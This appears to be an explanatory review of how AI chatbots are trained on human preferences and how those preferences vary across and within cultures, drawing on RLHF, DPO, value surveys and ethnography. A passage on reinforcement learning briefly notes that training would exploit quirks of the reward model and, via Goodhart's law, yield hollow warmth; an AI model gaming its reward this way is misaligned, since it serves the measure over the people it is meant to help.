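# Modelling human preferences across cultures in AI: methods from anthropology, psychology and machine learning

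## Background: training on preferences, and what "culture" means

Companies train AI chatbots partly on people's judgements of the chatbots' answers. These judgements differ both between societies and within them, so a chatbot's makers choose, on purpose or by default, whose judgements it will follow. For example, more than one reply is acceptable when someone writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that speaks of their faith, while others would find that presumptuous and would rather hear that healing takes time.

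For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between replies to everyday requests. In every country the choices clustered around a middle position, but many people leaned clearly toward traditional replies and many others toward secular ones. The English answers of 21 language models varied far less.

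Modelling human preferences across cultures means describing how those preferences vary and deciding what a model should do about the variation. The work draws on anthropology, psychology and machine learning, and researchers in these fields mean rather different things by "culture".

### How a chatbot learns from preferences

The first stage of building a chatbot, called pretraining, trains a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. A pretrained model can continue a text but is poor at conversation. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a model that follows the question "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", extending the pattern.

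Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with that by training the pretrained model to imitate example answers, after which it replies that the capital is Paris. Cultural choices already enter at this stage, because someone has to write or select the example condolences.

In the next stage, companies collect preference data, because people find it much easier to tell a better answer from a worse one than to write a good one themselves. Preference data records which of several model responses, called candidate answers, a person preferred. That person is usually called a rater or labeller. Some companies let raters mark how strongly they prefer one answer, on a scale of five or eight points, though engineers often reduce this to a winner and a loser before training. The winner may be a poor or even incorrect answer, because raters only compare it with the other candidates they are shown. For example,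 a rater who hoped for a prayer but saw two secular replies can only record a preference between those two.

Engineers then use the preference data to train a reward model, a second model that scores how much people would like an answer. Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here A and B are two answers to the same prompt, rA and rB are the reward model's scores for them, and exp is the exponential function. P is the predicted probability that a rater picks A. It is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when A's score is higher by 1, and about 88% when it is higher by 2. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same number to both doesn't change it. During training, engineers adjust the reward model to maximise the probability it assigns to the choices raters actually made.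 If 70 out of 100 raters picked A, the best-fitting difference is the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85. Pooling the votes this way discards any record of which raters picked B.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process would exploit every quirk of the reward model, so engineers add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the standard objective, which in words is to maximise

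average reward − β × KL(trained model, starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this change. In the objective's exact solution, the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score.

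When opinion is divided, that solution can exaggerate the majority's share. Suppose raters again split 70–30 in favour of A over B, and the starting model gave both answers equally often. The ideal trained model answers A 70% of the time at β = 1, matching the raters, but 99.98% of the time at β = 0.1. A reward model can therefore estimate a split accurately while the chatbot trained on it almost never gives the minority's answer.

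Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to rearrange the exact solution to express an answer's score, r, in terms of the chatbot's own probabilities: r equals β times the logarithm of (trained probability / starting probability), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The constant cancels because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. Engineers can then fit the resulting formula to the preference data by adjusting the chatbot directly.

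The best-known early use of the full sequence was OpenAI's InstructGPT, described by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used a team of 40 contractors and mostly English prompts, with about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. They write that the procedure fitted the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mainly their labellers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values. Labellers who had produced none of the training data liked the results about as much, which is some evidence that the 40 contractors' preferences were not unusual. Ouyang and colleagues left open how the model would perform with broader groups, or on prompts where people disagree.

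Post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, is longer in 2026 than it used to be and runs through many rounds. Lambert describes a growing share of it as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check establishes whether, for example, a mathematical answer is right. No such check exists for matters of tone and value, such as how to word a condolence, so developers still need some record of what people prefer. Other AI models now supply part of that record, but outsiders do not know how much.

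### Preference distributions and three forms of pluralism

A preference distribution is the share of a stated population that prefers each possible answer to a question. If 60% of a country's adults would choose the secular condolence, 25% the religious one and 15% a mixture, those three percentages are the distribution. The population must be stated because "aligned with Brazilians" and "aligned with Brazilians over sixty" are different claims. Each needs its own reference population, meaning the people whose judgements define success.

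A model can correctly predict a population's overall preferences while being wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, construct an example with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two figures correctly predicts 50% support overall but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

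Naming the population does not settle how a model should handle disagreements within it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three options, which Wu and Bodhwani illustrate with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets. In this example, 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access.

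Under Overton pluralism, the model presents the range of views that people hold, so it would lay out all three positions in one answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", political science's term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Somebody has to decide which views to include, and a careless decision produces false balance. Wu and Bodhwani also require that people actually support each position, since a model can look broad-minded by inventing views.

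Steerable pluralism means that a model answers faithfully from a particular perspective when asked to. A model told to prioritise people with limited mobility would reason from that priority and might well favour exemptions. It is easy to change a model's answer this way but much harder to show that the new answer is faithful. A model told to answer as a member of some group may caricature the group, and only evidence from real members can reveal this.

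A model with distributional pluralism gives different answers as often as the reference population gives them. Asked the question many times, it would pick broad expansion in half of its replies, exemptions in 30% and the status quo in 20%. Wu and Bodhwani write the condition as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where x is the question, y an answer and g the reference population, while P_M and P_H are the probabilities of that answer from the model and from the humans. This is what a researcher wants when using a model to pilot a survey. It also means repeating a harmful opinion in proportion to its popularity, a drawback that Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge, and for many open-ended questions nobody has collected the human frequencies to match.

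None of the three is best in every case. A reply drawn at random in proportion to national opinion does nothing for a mourner, and a balanced survey of the world's consoling traditions would seem strange to them. Steering suits the mourner better, at least when they have said something about what they believe. For the street question, the full range of positions may serve a voter best. One model also can't always do all three at once. If it sets out all three positions every time, it never gives the bare "expand them" that half the residents would give.

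Work on culture has favoured some of these aims over others. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) places cultural alignment under steerable pluralism, alongside personalization for individual users. But in a review of work available up to October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani found that slightly more studies with countries or regions as the reference pursued distributional pluralism (ten) than steerable pluralism (seven), with some studies counted under both. They found none at that level that met their criteria for Overton pluralism. There is therefore almost no research on whether a chatbot conveys the range of opinion within a country such as Indonesia.

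### What "culture" refers to

Many anthropologists see culture as meanings that people share and also fight over. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, trace this view through Franz Boas, who argued in the early twentieth century against describing a people by a list of traits, and Clifford Geertz, who described culture as "webs of significance". Geertz's method, thick description, records both an act and what it means to the people involved. In Erving Goffman's account, people also perform these meanings in front of one another and adjust them as they go. On this view, a prayer at a funeral has no fixed cultural value that a researcher could look up. An aunt may find it comforting while her nephew feels pressured by it, and their disagreement is part of the culture.

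Psychologists more often treat culture as something to measure. They use surveys to compare societies on values, such as the importance of religion, and they study habits of thought. *To Whom National Culture Matters* lists some influential concepts from around 1990: self-construal (roughly, whether people see themselves as separate from others or connected to them), cognitive style, and the tightness or looseness of a society's norms. Measurement makes large comparisons possible, but anthropologists object that it makes groups look more coherent than they are.

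In machine learning, "culture" is often just a label in a dataset, such as "Brazil" or "Portuguese". Such labels are attractive because they are inexpensive and survey data already include them. But AlKhamissi and colleagues examined 20 tests of models' cultural abilities and criticised treating countries as cultures and single annotators as their representatives. A language can also span continents, and Zhang and colleagues found both traditional and secular preferences in all five countries they studied. A country label identifies a reference population reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to what any one member of that population wants to hear after a death.

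Psychologists have a sampling problem that AI developers can easily repeat. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, pointed out that behavioural scientists made claims about all humans from samples in Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic (WEIRD) societies. They cited a count of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007 in which 96% of the people studied came from Western industrialised countries, home to 12% of the world's population. They also found that WEIRD people were often outliers compared with others, even in how strongly a visual illusion about the length of lines affects them.

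Henrich and colleagues deliberately left personal values out of their review because researchers already expected those to vary. They looked instead at traits that psychologists had assumed to be universal. The paper is therefore a warning about samples, and it offers no direct evidence about which chatbot answers people would like.

The warning still applies. In *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*, Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues (2026) examined 1,293 samples in five British psychology journals from 2021 to 2023. Of these, 67.6% came from Western countries and 8.7% from Latin America, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined. Researchers recruited more than a third of the samples online, but this does not solve the problem, because workers on online recruitment platforms tend to be younger, more educated, more liberal and less religious than other people in their countries. An AI company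 that hires its raters the same way should expect the same skew, and the difference in religiosity matters most when the raters judge answers to a question about religious consolation.

### Three tasks inside one phrase

Engineers sometimes speak of "tuning" a model's preference distribution as though it were one operation. It combines three, and they call for different skills.

Someone must choose which population's preferences to model. A company building a Portuguese-language chatbot could choose Brazilians, all Portuguese speakers, or the people who use the product, and it could give a religious minority more weight than its share of the population. The choice depends on the product's purpose and on what is fair, so it can't be made from data alone, and people can reasonably object to it.

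Estimating that population's distribution is a job for survey methodologists and fieldworkers. They have to reach a fair sample, ask questions that mean the same thing to everyone, and offer candidate answers that include what people want. Their estimate has a margin of error, which grows as the groups get smaller.

Fitting the model to the estimate is an engineering problem that comes only after that, and it can fail or succeed independently of the earlier steps. It failed when training turned the 70–30 split into near-unanimity. It succeeded with InstructGPT, where labellers preferred the largest model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time, so Ouyang and colleagues had clearly fitted their model to somebody's preferences. Those preferences came from a team of 40 contractors, whom OpenAI had selected for their performance on a screening test.

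## How cross-cultural psychology measures differences in values

Cross-cultural psychologists define a population and then try to give everyone in it a known chance of being interviewed, which is quite different from how OpenAI recruits people. AI researchers borrow heavily from the resulting surveys, using their value dimensions, country scores and sometimes respondents' answers. They also inherit some problems that psychologists have argued about for decades.

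### How a value survey is built

The best-known of these surveys is the World Values Survey, founded in 1981 by the American political scientist Ronald Inglehart. National teams have since carried it out in more than 120 societies. In the seventh wave, which began in 2017, the target population in each country was all adult residents of private households, whatever their citizenship or language. This excluded people in prisons, barracks and care homes.

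Interviewers usually go to a sample of districts and then to households within them. Neighbours tend to resemble one another, so 1,200 interviews clustered like this give less precise estimates than 1,200 with people chosen at random across the country. The organisers therefore set an effective sample size, meaning the size of a simple random sample that would be equally precise. It is 1,200 for most countries, 1,000 for those with fewer than two million people, and at least 1,500 for large and diverse ones such as India and Brazil. With 1,200 people, the margin of error on a 50% result is about 3 percentage points. A religious minority that makes up 5% of the country contributes only about 60 people, and its margin is about 13 points. A company that wants to model the minority's preferences would need to survey that minority separately.

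Each national team must translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of the population speaks. In a country with dozens of languages, many people will have to answer in a second language or not at all. Most interviews take place face to face, but respondents in the United States answered online or by telephone, and those in Australia and Japan answered online or by post. People are often more candid in a web form than in person with an interviewer, so part of an apparent difference between countries can come from how the teams collected the answers.

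The World Values Survey grew out of the European Values Study, and both still run. Their combined records, the Integrated Values Surveys, contain 666,907 interviews from between 1981 and 2022, according to the World Values Survey's *WVS/EVS trend 1981-2022* (2024). Some machine-learning papers use the same name for a smaller joint file that covers only the latest round. The smaller file includes more than 156,000 people in 92 countries, according to the European Values Study's *New dataset versions*. The eighth wave of the World Values Survey began in January 2024, with fieldwork planned until 2026, so an engineer who uses the smaller file in late 2026 will be working with answers that are three to nine years old.

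The age of the data matters because values change. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tracked 40 questions across 76 countries and found that national averages had grown further apart on 27 of them, most sharply on tolerance and self-expression. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of respondents who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. For the seven questions that diverged most, though, the gap widened mainly up to the fifth survey wave and then levelled off.

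### From many answers to a few dimensions

A value survey leaves the researcher with hundreds of columns of answers, many of which overlap. People who call religion very important also tend to favour obedience in children and to take pride in their nation, and one underlying position could account for all three. Factor analysis is the statistical method for finding such positions, or value dimensions. For a single question, the usual model is

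answer = τ + λ × η + ε

where η (eta) is the person's position on the dimension. The loading, λ (lambda), is how strongly the answer follows that position. The intercept, τ (tau), is the answer to expect from someone at zero on the dimension, and ε (epsilon) is everything else that affects the answer.

If two questions load on the same dimension at 0.8 and 0.5, on standardised scales, their answers should correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Software estimates the loadings that best reproduce all the observed correlations. The researcher still has to decide how many dimensions to keep, how to rotate the axes and what to name them. The correlations don't determine these choices, and researchers have summarised similar data with one dimension, two, or many more. Researchers must also choose whether to analyse individuals' answers or country averages, which can produce different dimensions.

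Inglehart and Christian Welzel, another political scientist, kept two dimensions, which *Cultural values* traces to a factor analysis of ten questions. On the first, traditional societies stress religion, parent–child ties and deference to authority, while secular-rational societies put less weight on all three. The second runs from survival values, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as equality and a say in public decisions, according to *The interplay of migration and cultural similarity between countries*. Plotting national averages on the two axes gives the Inglehart–Welzel map. Researchers also score individuals on these axes, as Zhang and colleagues did with their participants' choices of reply.

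The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede derived his original dimensions from surveys of IBM employees in 40 countries between 1967 and 1973. They were power distance (how far people accept inequality of power), individualism, masculinity (putting achievement and competition ahead of care and quality of life) and uncertainty avoidance (unease in unpredictable situations). Surveying a single company held the employer constant, but IBM's staff were far from representative of any country's population. The 2013 questionnaire has four questions for each of six dimensions and produces scores for countries, according to *Diversity of COVID-19 News Media Coverage across 17 Countries*.

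Hofstede's country-level analysis yields no scores for individuals. Fischer, Vauclair and colleagues recount in *Are individual-level and country-level value structures different* that Hofstede did not find matching dimensions among individuals. A pattern among countries can be reversed among the people within them. In an invented example, 60% of people in country A pray daily and 60% prize obedience, while in country B both figures are 30%. The country where more people pray is also the one where more people prize obedience. But if only 20% of people in A do both, and nobody in B does, then in each country those who pray are less likely to prize obedience than those who don't. Drawing conclusions about individuals from a pattern among groups is known as the ecological fallacy.

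Shalom Schwartz, an Israeli psychologist, built separate sets of values for individuals and for countries. The individual set has ten values, among them benevolence, tradition and power, arranged in a circle so that compatible values are neighbours and conflicting ones are opposite each other. Researchers have given the original questionnaire mainly to students and teachers. A shorter one, which they have given to representative samples in Europe, describes people and asks respondents how similar they are to each.

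GLOBE, a study of leadership, surveyed about 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies, as Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) note in *PLURAL*. The managers described their society both as it was and as they thought it should be, and the project scored each society on nine dimensions, such as future orientation. The scores describe societies, but they reflect the views of middle managers, and the people they managed might have described the same society differently.

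### How much of the variation lies between countries

Research suggests that people's values vary more within countries than between them, so a national average is a poor guide to what an individual values. In results pooled from 558 studies with questionnaires like Hofstede's, covering 32 countries and regions, differences between countries accounted for only 16% to 21% of the variation, depending on the dimension. The share for individuals is probably lower still, because the pooled data consisted of averages for whole samples, which hide most of the disagreement among individuals. A separate analysis of attitudes to work found that about 85% of the variation was within countries.

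*Whence differences in value priorities* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) compared three large datasets, including Schwartz's own questionnaire in 67 countries and the World Values Survey in 62. It found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. Values concerning autonomy, relatedness and competence were highly important everywhere. Only conformity values seemed suitable for measuring culture as a system of shared meanings.

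Yet a classifier can often predict a person's nationality from their full set of answers. Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple one on answers to the joint survey, and it picked the right country out of five 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. This is compatible with large variation within countries, because small differences between countries add up over many questions.

Suppose two countries' average answers differ by 0.3 standard deviations on every question, and answers in each country follow a bell curve of the same width. Nationality then accounts for only about 2% of the variation in any one answer. The best rule for guessing a person's country from one answer uses a cut-off halfway between the two averages, 0.15 standard deviations from each. The guess is right about 56% of the time, because about 56% of a bell curve lies below the point 0.15 standard deviations above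 its mean.

If each person's score is the average of 40 independent answers, the gap between countries is still 0.3, but the spread among individuals shrinks by a factor of √40, or about 6.3. The gap is then 1.9 of these smaller standard deviations, and the cut-off lies 0.95 from each country's average. The guess is therefore right Φ(0.95) of the time, or about 83%.

Real answers are not independent. If all 40 partly reflect one attitude, so that every pair correlates at 0.1 within each country, accuracy drops to about 67%. A classifier can also use differences unrelated to values, such as national habits in using the answer scale, so the 89.4% is not a pure measure of how far values differ.

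A person's country is a poor guide to any single answer, even though the country can be inferred from 40 answers. On any one of these questions, a random person from the lower-scoring country will outscore a random person from the higher-scoring one about 42% of the time. The gap between Australia and Pakistan on obedience is wide, but on Jackson and Medvedev's figures, a chatbot that assumed a Pakistani parent would name obedience as an important quality would still be wrong about half the time.

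Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) argue in *On "Nationology"* that culture is collective by definition, so differences among individuals are the wrong thing to count. They picture a nation as a gravitational field that draws the people who grow up in it toward a common centre, with subcultures moving inside its orbit. In their view, averaging cancels out individual quirks and reveals that centre. The World Values Survey's *Nationology* (2021) summarises their evidence that, once they averaged answers by town and region, nations captured most of the remaining variation, and ethnic, linguistic and religious groupings added almost nothing.

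Averaging raises the share of variation that lies between countries, whatever the culture is like. In the two-country example, grouping people into towns of 100, with no differences between towns in the same country, raises that share from 2% to 69% without changing anyone's values. The finding is evidence against sharp regional divisions, since averaging would not have hidden those, but it doesn't make the national average a better predictor of one person's values.

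Critics also doubt that nations are the best groups to use. In the pooled Hofstede-style data, occupation accounted for about half the variation in power distance, far more than country did, and individualism was more closely related to wealth than to geography. However, country explained more of the variation in masculinity than occupation did. Others object to using national averages, because a country split between devout and secular people can have the same mean as one where everybody is moderately religious. They would describe a culture by how often each set of priorities occurs in it, which is much closer to the preference distribution that a designer of a pluralistic model needs.

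### What spoils a comparison

These comparisons assume that people with the same values give the same answers, but often they don't. Some people tend to agree with statements regardless of content, a habit psychologists call acquiescence. They may agree both that religion should guide public life and that religion should stay out of public life. If the habit is more common in one country, people there will seem to care more about everything on the questionnaire.

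Survey designers can word some statements in the opposite direction, so that a habit of agreeing with everything (acquiescence) cancels out. They can also subtract each person's average answer from each of their answers, which leaves only relative priorities but also removes any genuine tendency to care more about everything. Strack and Dobewall instead used European Social Survey data from 33 countries to estimate acquiescence as a separate component of the answers, alongside two broad value contrasts from Schwartz's theory.

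People also differ in how they use rating scales. Suppose 80% of people in each of two countries agree with a statement and 20% disagree. On a five-point scale, people in one country answer 5 or 1 and average 4.2, while people in the other answer 4 or 2 and average 3.6. If they differ only in how they use the scale, a researcher comparing averages would report a difference in values where none exists. Counting how many people agree avoids the mistake here, but discards real differences in strength of feeling. Engineers lose the same information when they reduce raters' graded preferences to which option each rater preferred.

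The reference-group effect is harder to spot. It arises because people often judge themselves against those around them, so a man who prays once a day may call himself "not very religious" in a devout village and "very religious" in a secular city. This tends to shrink the measured differences between countries and can even reverse them. Asking how often someone prays is therefore safer than asking how religious they are. However, Fischer and Schwartz tested whether this effect or response styles could explain their survey results, and ruled both out.

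### Testing for measurement invariance

Measurement invariance is the condition that a question measures the same thing in the same way in each group. The equation for a single answer shows what can go wrong. If the loading λ is the same in countries A and B,

difference in average answers = (τA − τB) + λ × (ηA − ηB)

where ηA and ηB are now the countries' average positions on the dimension. Only the last part is a difference in values. If the usual translation of "obedience" sounds gentler in one language, people there might rate it half a point higher than equally strict parents elsewhere. The intercepts then differ by 0.5, and so do the averages, even though the values are identical.

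Loadings can also differ between cultures. Going to funeral prayers may be a good sign of faith in one place and mostly a courtesy to the family in another. A religiosity scale that includes it would partly measure politeness in the second place.

Researchers check for these problems with multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. They fit the equation to every country's data at once, then add restrictions step by step.

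| Type of invariance | What must be the same in every group | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which dimension | The general structure of values |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How a value relates to age, behaviour or other values |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average scores |

After adding each restriction, researchers check whether the model fits the data noticeably worse. Under a common rule of thumb, they accept the restriction if the comparative fit index, on which 1 is a perfect fit, falls by no more than 0.01.

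Schwartz's scale in the European Social Survey passes the configural and metric tests, but scalar invariance holds only within some groups of countries. A researcher can therefore use the scale to test whether older people value tradition more in every country surveyed, but not to rank all those countries by how much their people value tradition on average.

When scalar invariance fails, it may be enough to let the intercepts of a few questions differ between cultures while holding the rest equal, an approach known as partial invariance. Dropping those questions is simpler, but the scale may then cover less of the value it was meant to measure. If most of the intercepts differ, researchers should compare relationships between variables rather than averages.

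Passing the tests isn't conclusive either. If a bias shifts the answers to every question in a scale in proportion to the question's loading, it looks the same in the model as a real difference in values. A reference-group effect could do this by making everyone in a devout country understate their religiosity. Evidence about behaviour therefore remains useful even when a scale passes the tests.

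### What people want from AI itself

Value surveys mostly cover family, faith, work and politics, but Ge, Xu and colleagues asked about AI directly in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024). They began with two models of how a person relates to the world. In the independent model, people see themselves as separate individuals who act on their surroundings, while in the interdependent model they see themselves as connected to their surroundings and adjust to them. Earlier research had associated European Americans mainly with independence, Chinese people with interdependence, and African Americans with both.

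In a pilot study, 373 people chose among seven pictures of a person and an environment, with arrows whose sizes showed which influenced the other more. Chinese respondents' ideal gave the environment more influence over the person than the American groups' ideals did, averaging 3.62 on the seven-point scale, compared with 4.20 for African Americans and 4.47 for European Americans.

The main study had 348 participants: 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese. Each read about one of six imagined AI systems, such as one that manages a home or one that monitors endangered species. They rated how important it was for people to control the system and feel connected to it. They then made nine either/or choices about their ideal AI, such as whether it should have feelings or stay unobtrusively in the background. In each pair, one option gave the AI more capacity to influence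 people.

| | European American | African American | Chinese | Variation between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 5% |
| Importance of connection (1–5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 17% |
| Choices giving AI more influence | 24% | 36% | 68% | 33% |

Differences within the groups accounted for 95% of the variation in how much people wanted control, and even the Chinese respondents wanted it on average. The groups differed much more on connection and influence. For example, 82% of Chinese respondents wanted an AI with feelings, compared with 44% of African Americans and 24% of European Americans. A dataset that labelled both American groups "United States" would hide the gap between them.

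The 33% is not directly comparable with the 16% to 21% from the Hofstede-style studies, because Ge and colleagues chose groups they expected to differ, and because combining nine choices into one score reduces noise, as averaging 40 answers did in the worked example. Their samples also came from online panels and differed in more than culture. The Chinese respondents were younger, about 70% male, and higher on their country's income scale. The differences in their answers remained after adjustment for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, which makes those explanations less likely but cannot rule out others.

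The questions were new, and Ge and colleagues say that their validity needs further work. Answers to the nine choices were consistent with one another (reliability of 0.86, where 1 is perfect), but this does not show that "autonomy" or "needs care" meant the same thing in English and Simplified Chinese. Participants also imagined an ideal AI rather than using a real one, and someone who wants an AI with feelings may not welcome a chatbot that says it is sad about their mother's death.

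## How anthropology describes shared and disputed meanings

A survey can count how many people want an AI with feelings, but it can't show what they imagine such an AI doing in a particular situation, such as a funeral. To find out, anthropologists usually spend time with the people concerned, watch what they do and ask them about it. Some anthropologists also use cultural consensus theory, a statistical method, to check whether a group shares a set of answers.

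### Fieldwork and thick description

Ethnography is the study of a way of life by taking part in it. Fieldworkers typically stay for one to three years and take detailed notes. People can be slow to accept them. In *Deep play*, Geertz (1972) recalls that when he and his wife moved into a Balinese village of about 500 people in April 1958, almost everyone acted as if the couple were not there. Anyone they cornered said nothing, or mumbled a meaningless "yes" that a survey interviewer would have recorded as agreement.

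Fieldworkers distinguish emic categories, which the people being studied use, from etic categories, which outsiders use to compare societies. The scale from traditional to secular-rational values is etic. A Brazilian Catholic and a Brazilian Pentecostal might have the same score on it and still want quite different words after a death. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a similar distinction with a slot machine, which an AI researcher might accurately call an "n-armed bandit", though the term would make little sense to most gamblers.

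Thick description is meant to capture what an action means to insiders. In *The Interpretation of Cultures*, Geertz (1973) took the idea from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who imagined two boys rapidly closing their right eyelids. One has a twitch and the other is winking at a friend. A third boy parodies the wink to amuse his friends, and may practise the parody in front of a mirror. A camera would record the same movement every time. The thin description of the rehearsal is that the boy closed his eyelid, and the thick description is that he was practising a parody of someone else's clumsy wink. Winking also depends on a public code, because the people being winked at have to know what winking is.

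Geertz's most famous subject was the Balinese cockfight. In a thin description, men fit metal spurs to two birds, bet on them and watch until one dies. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) summarises what a thick description adds. The birds stand for their owners' masculinity, the men are often among the most respected in the community, and they stake far more than the chance of winning money could justify. They bet to show their loyalties and to save face, which someone with only the betting records might mistake for recklessness.

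It is hard to know when an interpretation like this is right. Geertz warned against trusting an account because it is coherent, since "there is nothing so coherent as a paranoid's delusion or a swindler's story". *Deep play* has become a model of fieldwork, yet *Deeper Play* (2015) objects that after the first few pages it contains very little description of particular events. That leaves readers with little to check the interpretation against.

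People involved in an event may also disagree about what it means. Geertz retells a story from the Moroccan highlands in 1912, where Berber tribesmen robbed a Jewish trader named Cohen and killed two of his visitors. Under a traditional trade pact, Cohen was owed several times the value of his goods. He and an allied sheikh seized the tribe's flock, then negotiated a payment of 500 sheep. Cohen and both groups of Berbers considered this a proper settlement. The French, who had abolished such pacts, decided that Cohen was spying for rebels, imprisoned him and kept the sheep.

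### What a recorded choice leaves out

Preference data is a very thin description. It might record that a rater saw two condolences, one with a prayer and one without, and picked the one without, but not why. Raters could make that choice for quite different reasons, and would then want different things in a slightly different conversation.

| Why the rater picked the secular reply | What the rater would want if the mourner had just come from church |
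|---|---|
| The rater isn't religious and finds prayers empty | Probably still a secular reply |
| The rater is devout but thinks a machine shouldn't pray | Some mention of the mourner's faith, with no prayer |
| The prayer came from the wrong religion | A Christian prayer |
| The rater assumed that the company wanted neutral answers | Impossible to tell |

These raters produce identical records, so a reward model trained on them will treat the raters as agreeing completely. Hiring more people to make the same comparison only adds more copies of the same ambiguous record. It would help to have the raters also judge a reply that mentions faith without praying, because many of the devout ones would then answer differently from the non-religious ones. Asking them for their reasons would help too, though people can't always explain their choices, and some will give whatever reason sounds most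 respectable.

### Whether developers can read values off behaviour

Schmer-Galunder thinks the problem is more fundamental than ambiguous data. *Culture in the Code* argues that values arise in social practice and can't simply be extracted from individuals. It disputes all the assumptions it attributes to developers: that they can infer values from behaviour and express them as numbers, that the numbers capture what matters, and that a precisely defined value is a suitable target for optimisation.

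In the anthropologist Marcel Mauss's work on gifts, for example, someone who receives a gift is obliged to give something in return, but only after some time has passed. Reciprocating immediately would turn the gift into a purchase. An analyst with only a record of who gave what to whom would miss this unless they already knew that the delay mattered. Schmer-Galunder calls training on such stripped-down signals "thin alignment". Alondra Nelson's term for the alternative is "thick alignment", which studies how values emerge and what they mean to people.

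This is a good argument against inferring values from isolated choices, but a weaker one against inferring them from behaviour in general. Ethnographers can't see values directly either. Geertz insisted that they attend to behaviour "with some exactness", because people express culture through what they do. Ethnographers observe much more behaviour, including speech, along with the circumstances in which it happens, so the practical lesson is to collect richer evidence.

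The objections to optimisation vary in strength. Schmer-Galunder says that optimisers assume more is always better, whereas a virtue such as courage has a right amount. But a reward model can give its highest score to a reply with two sentences of sympathy, and lower scores to replies with none or twenty. The objection based on Goodhart's law is more convincing. The law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If raters reward warm-sounding replies, training may produce a chatbot whose warmth seems hollow to mourners. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model reduces this problem but does not prevent it.

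### What a developer would do differently

Schmer-Galunder deliberately offers a change of outlook rather than a procedure. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025) are more specific in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*. They want models to produce "thick outputs", which are responses that get the facts right and also reflect implicit meanings such as respect and hierarchy. They set three conditions. The model must represent a deliberately narrow cultural context, it must be able to produce thick outputs, and each output must fit the cultural cues in the user's prompt. On this view, alignment is a property of a particular conversation, so they doubt that general-purpose benchmarks can measure it.

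Suppose a company wanted to improve its chatbot's condolences in Brazil along these lines. It might begin with a single setting, such as messages in the first week after a death in one city. Fieldworkers would find out who normally speaks to the mourners, what they say, and what people dread hearing. Writers would draft candidate replies from these findings, so a rater who wanted a prayer would be less likely to see only secular ones. Raters would explain their choices, and the company would keep the explanations. The chatbot could ask about a user's beliefs when the prompt gave no clue to them. Later, fieldworkers would meet people who had used the chatbot and ask how its replies came across.

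All this could take months for one situation in one city, and people bring chatbots an enormous range of situations. Schmer-Galunder concedes that fieldwork is impractical as a general solution.

Kommers and colleagues argue that large institutions have relied on thin descriptions because only people could write and interpret thick ones. They think language models could do part of this work. Their most concrete proposal concerns qualitative coding, in which a researcher defines something to look for in a text, such as the way people punctuate when enraged, and trained assistants score each text from 0 to 3. An expert normally has to design a new coding scheme for every study. Kommers and colleagues suggest that a language model could both write and apply the scheme, while professional coders check a sample.

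A model could probably sort 50,000 raters' explanations into groups such as "not religious" and "machines shouldn't pray", which would preserve a lot of information that companies now throw away. It is less clear that a model could do the fieldwork. Checking a sample shows whether the model applies the categories as the coders do, but it won't reveal a distinction that the raters were too polite to write down. Language models are also very good at producing coherent accounts, and Geertz warned against trusting an account because it is coherent.

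The scoring scheme in *Meaning Is Not A Metric* also produces a number. Kommers and colleagues accept that thickness is a matter of degree. They warn that their plan could hide standardisation instead of removing it, or work so well that a government could use it to search its citizens' writing for disloyalty. None of the three papers, by Kommers and colleagues, Orlowski and colleagues, and Schmer-Galunder, tested a thick method on a working chatbot, so they do not show how much mourners would benefit.

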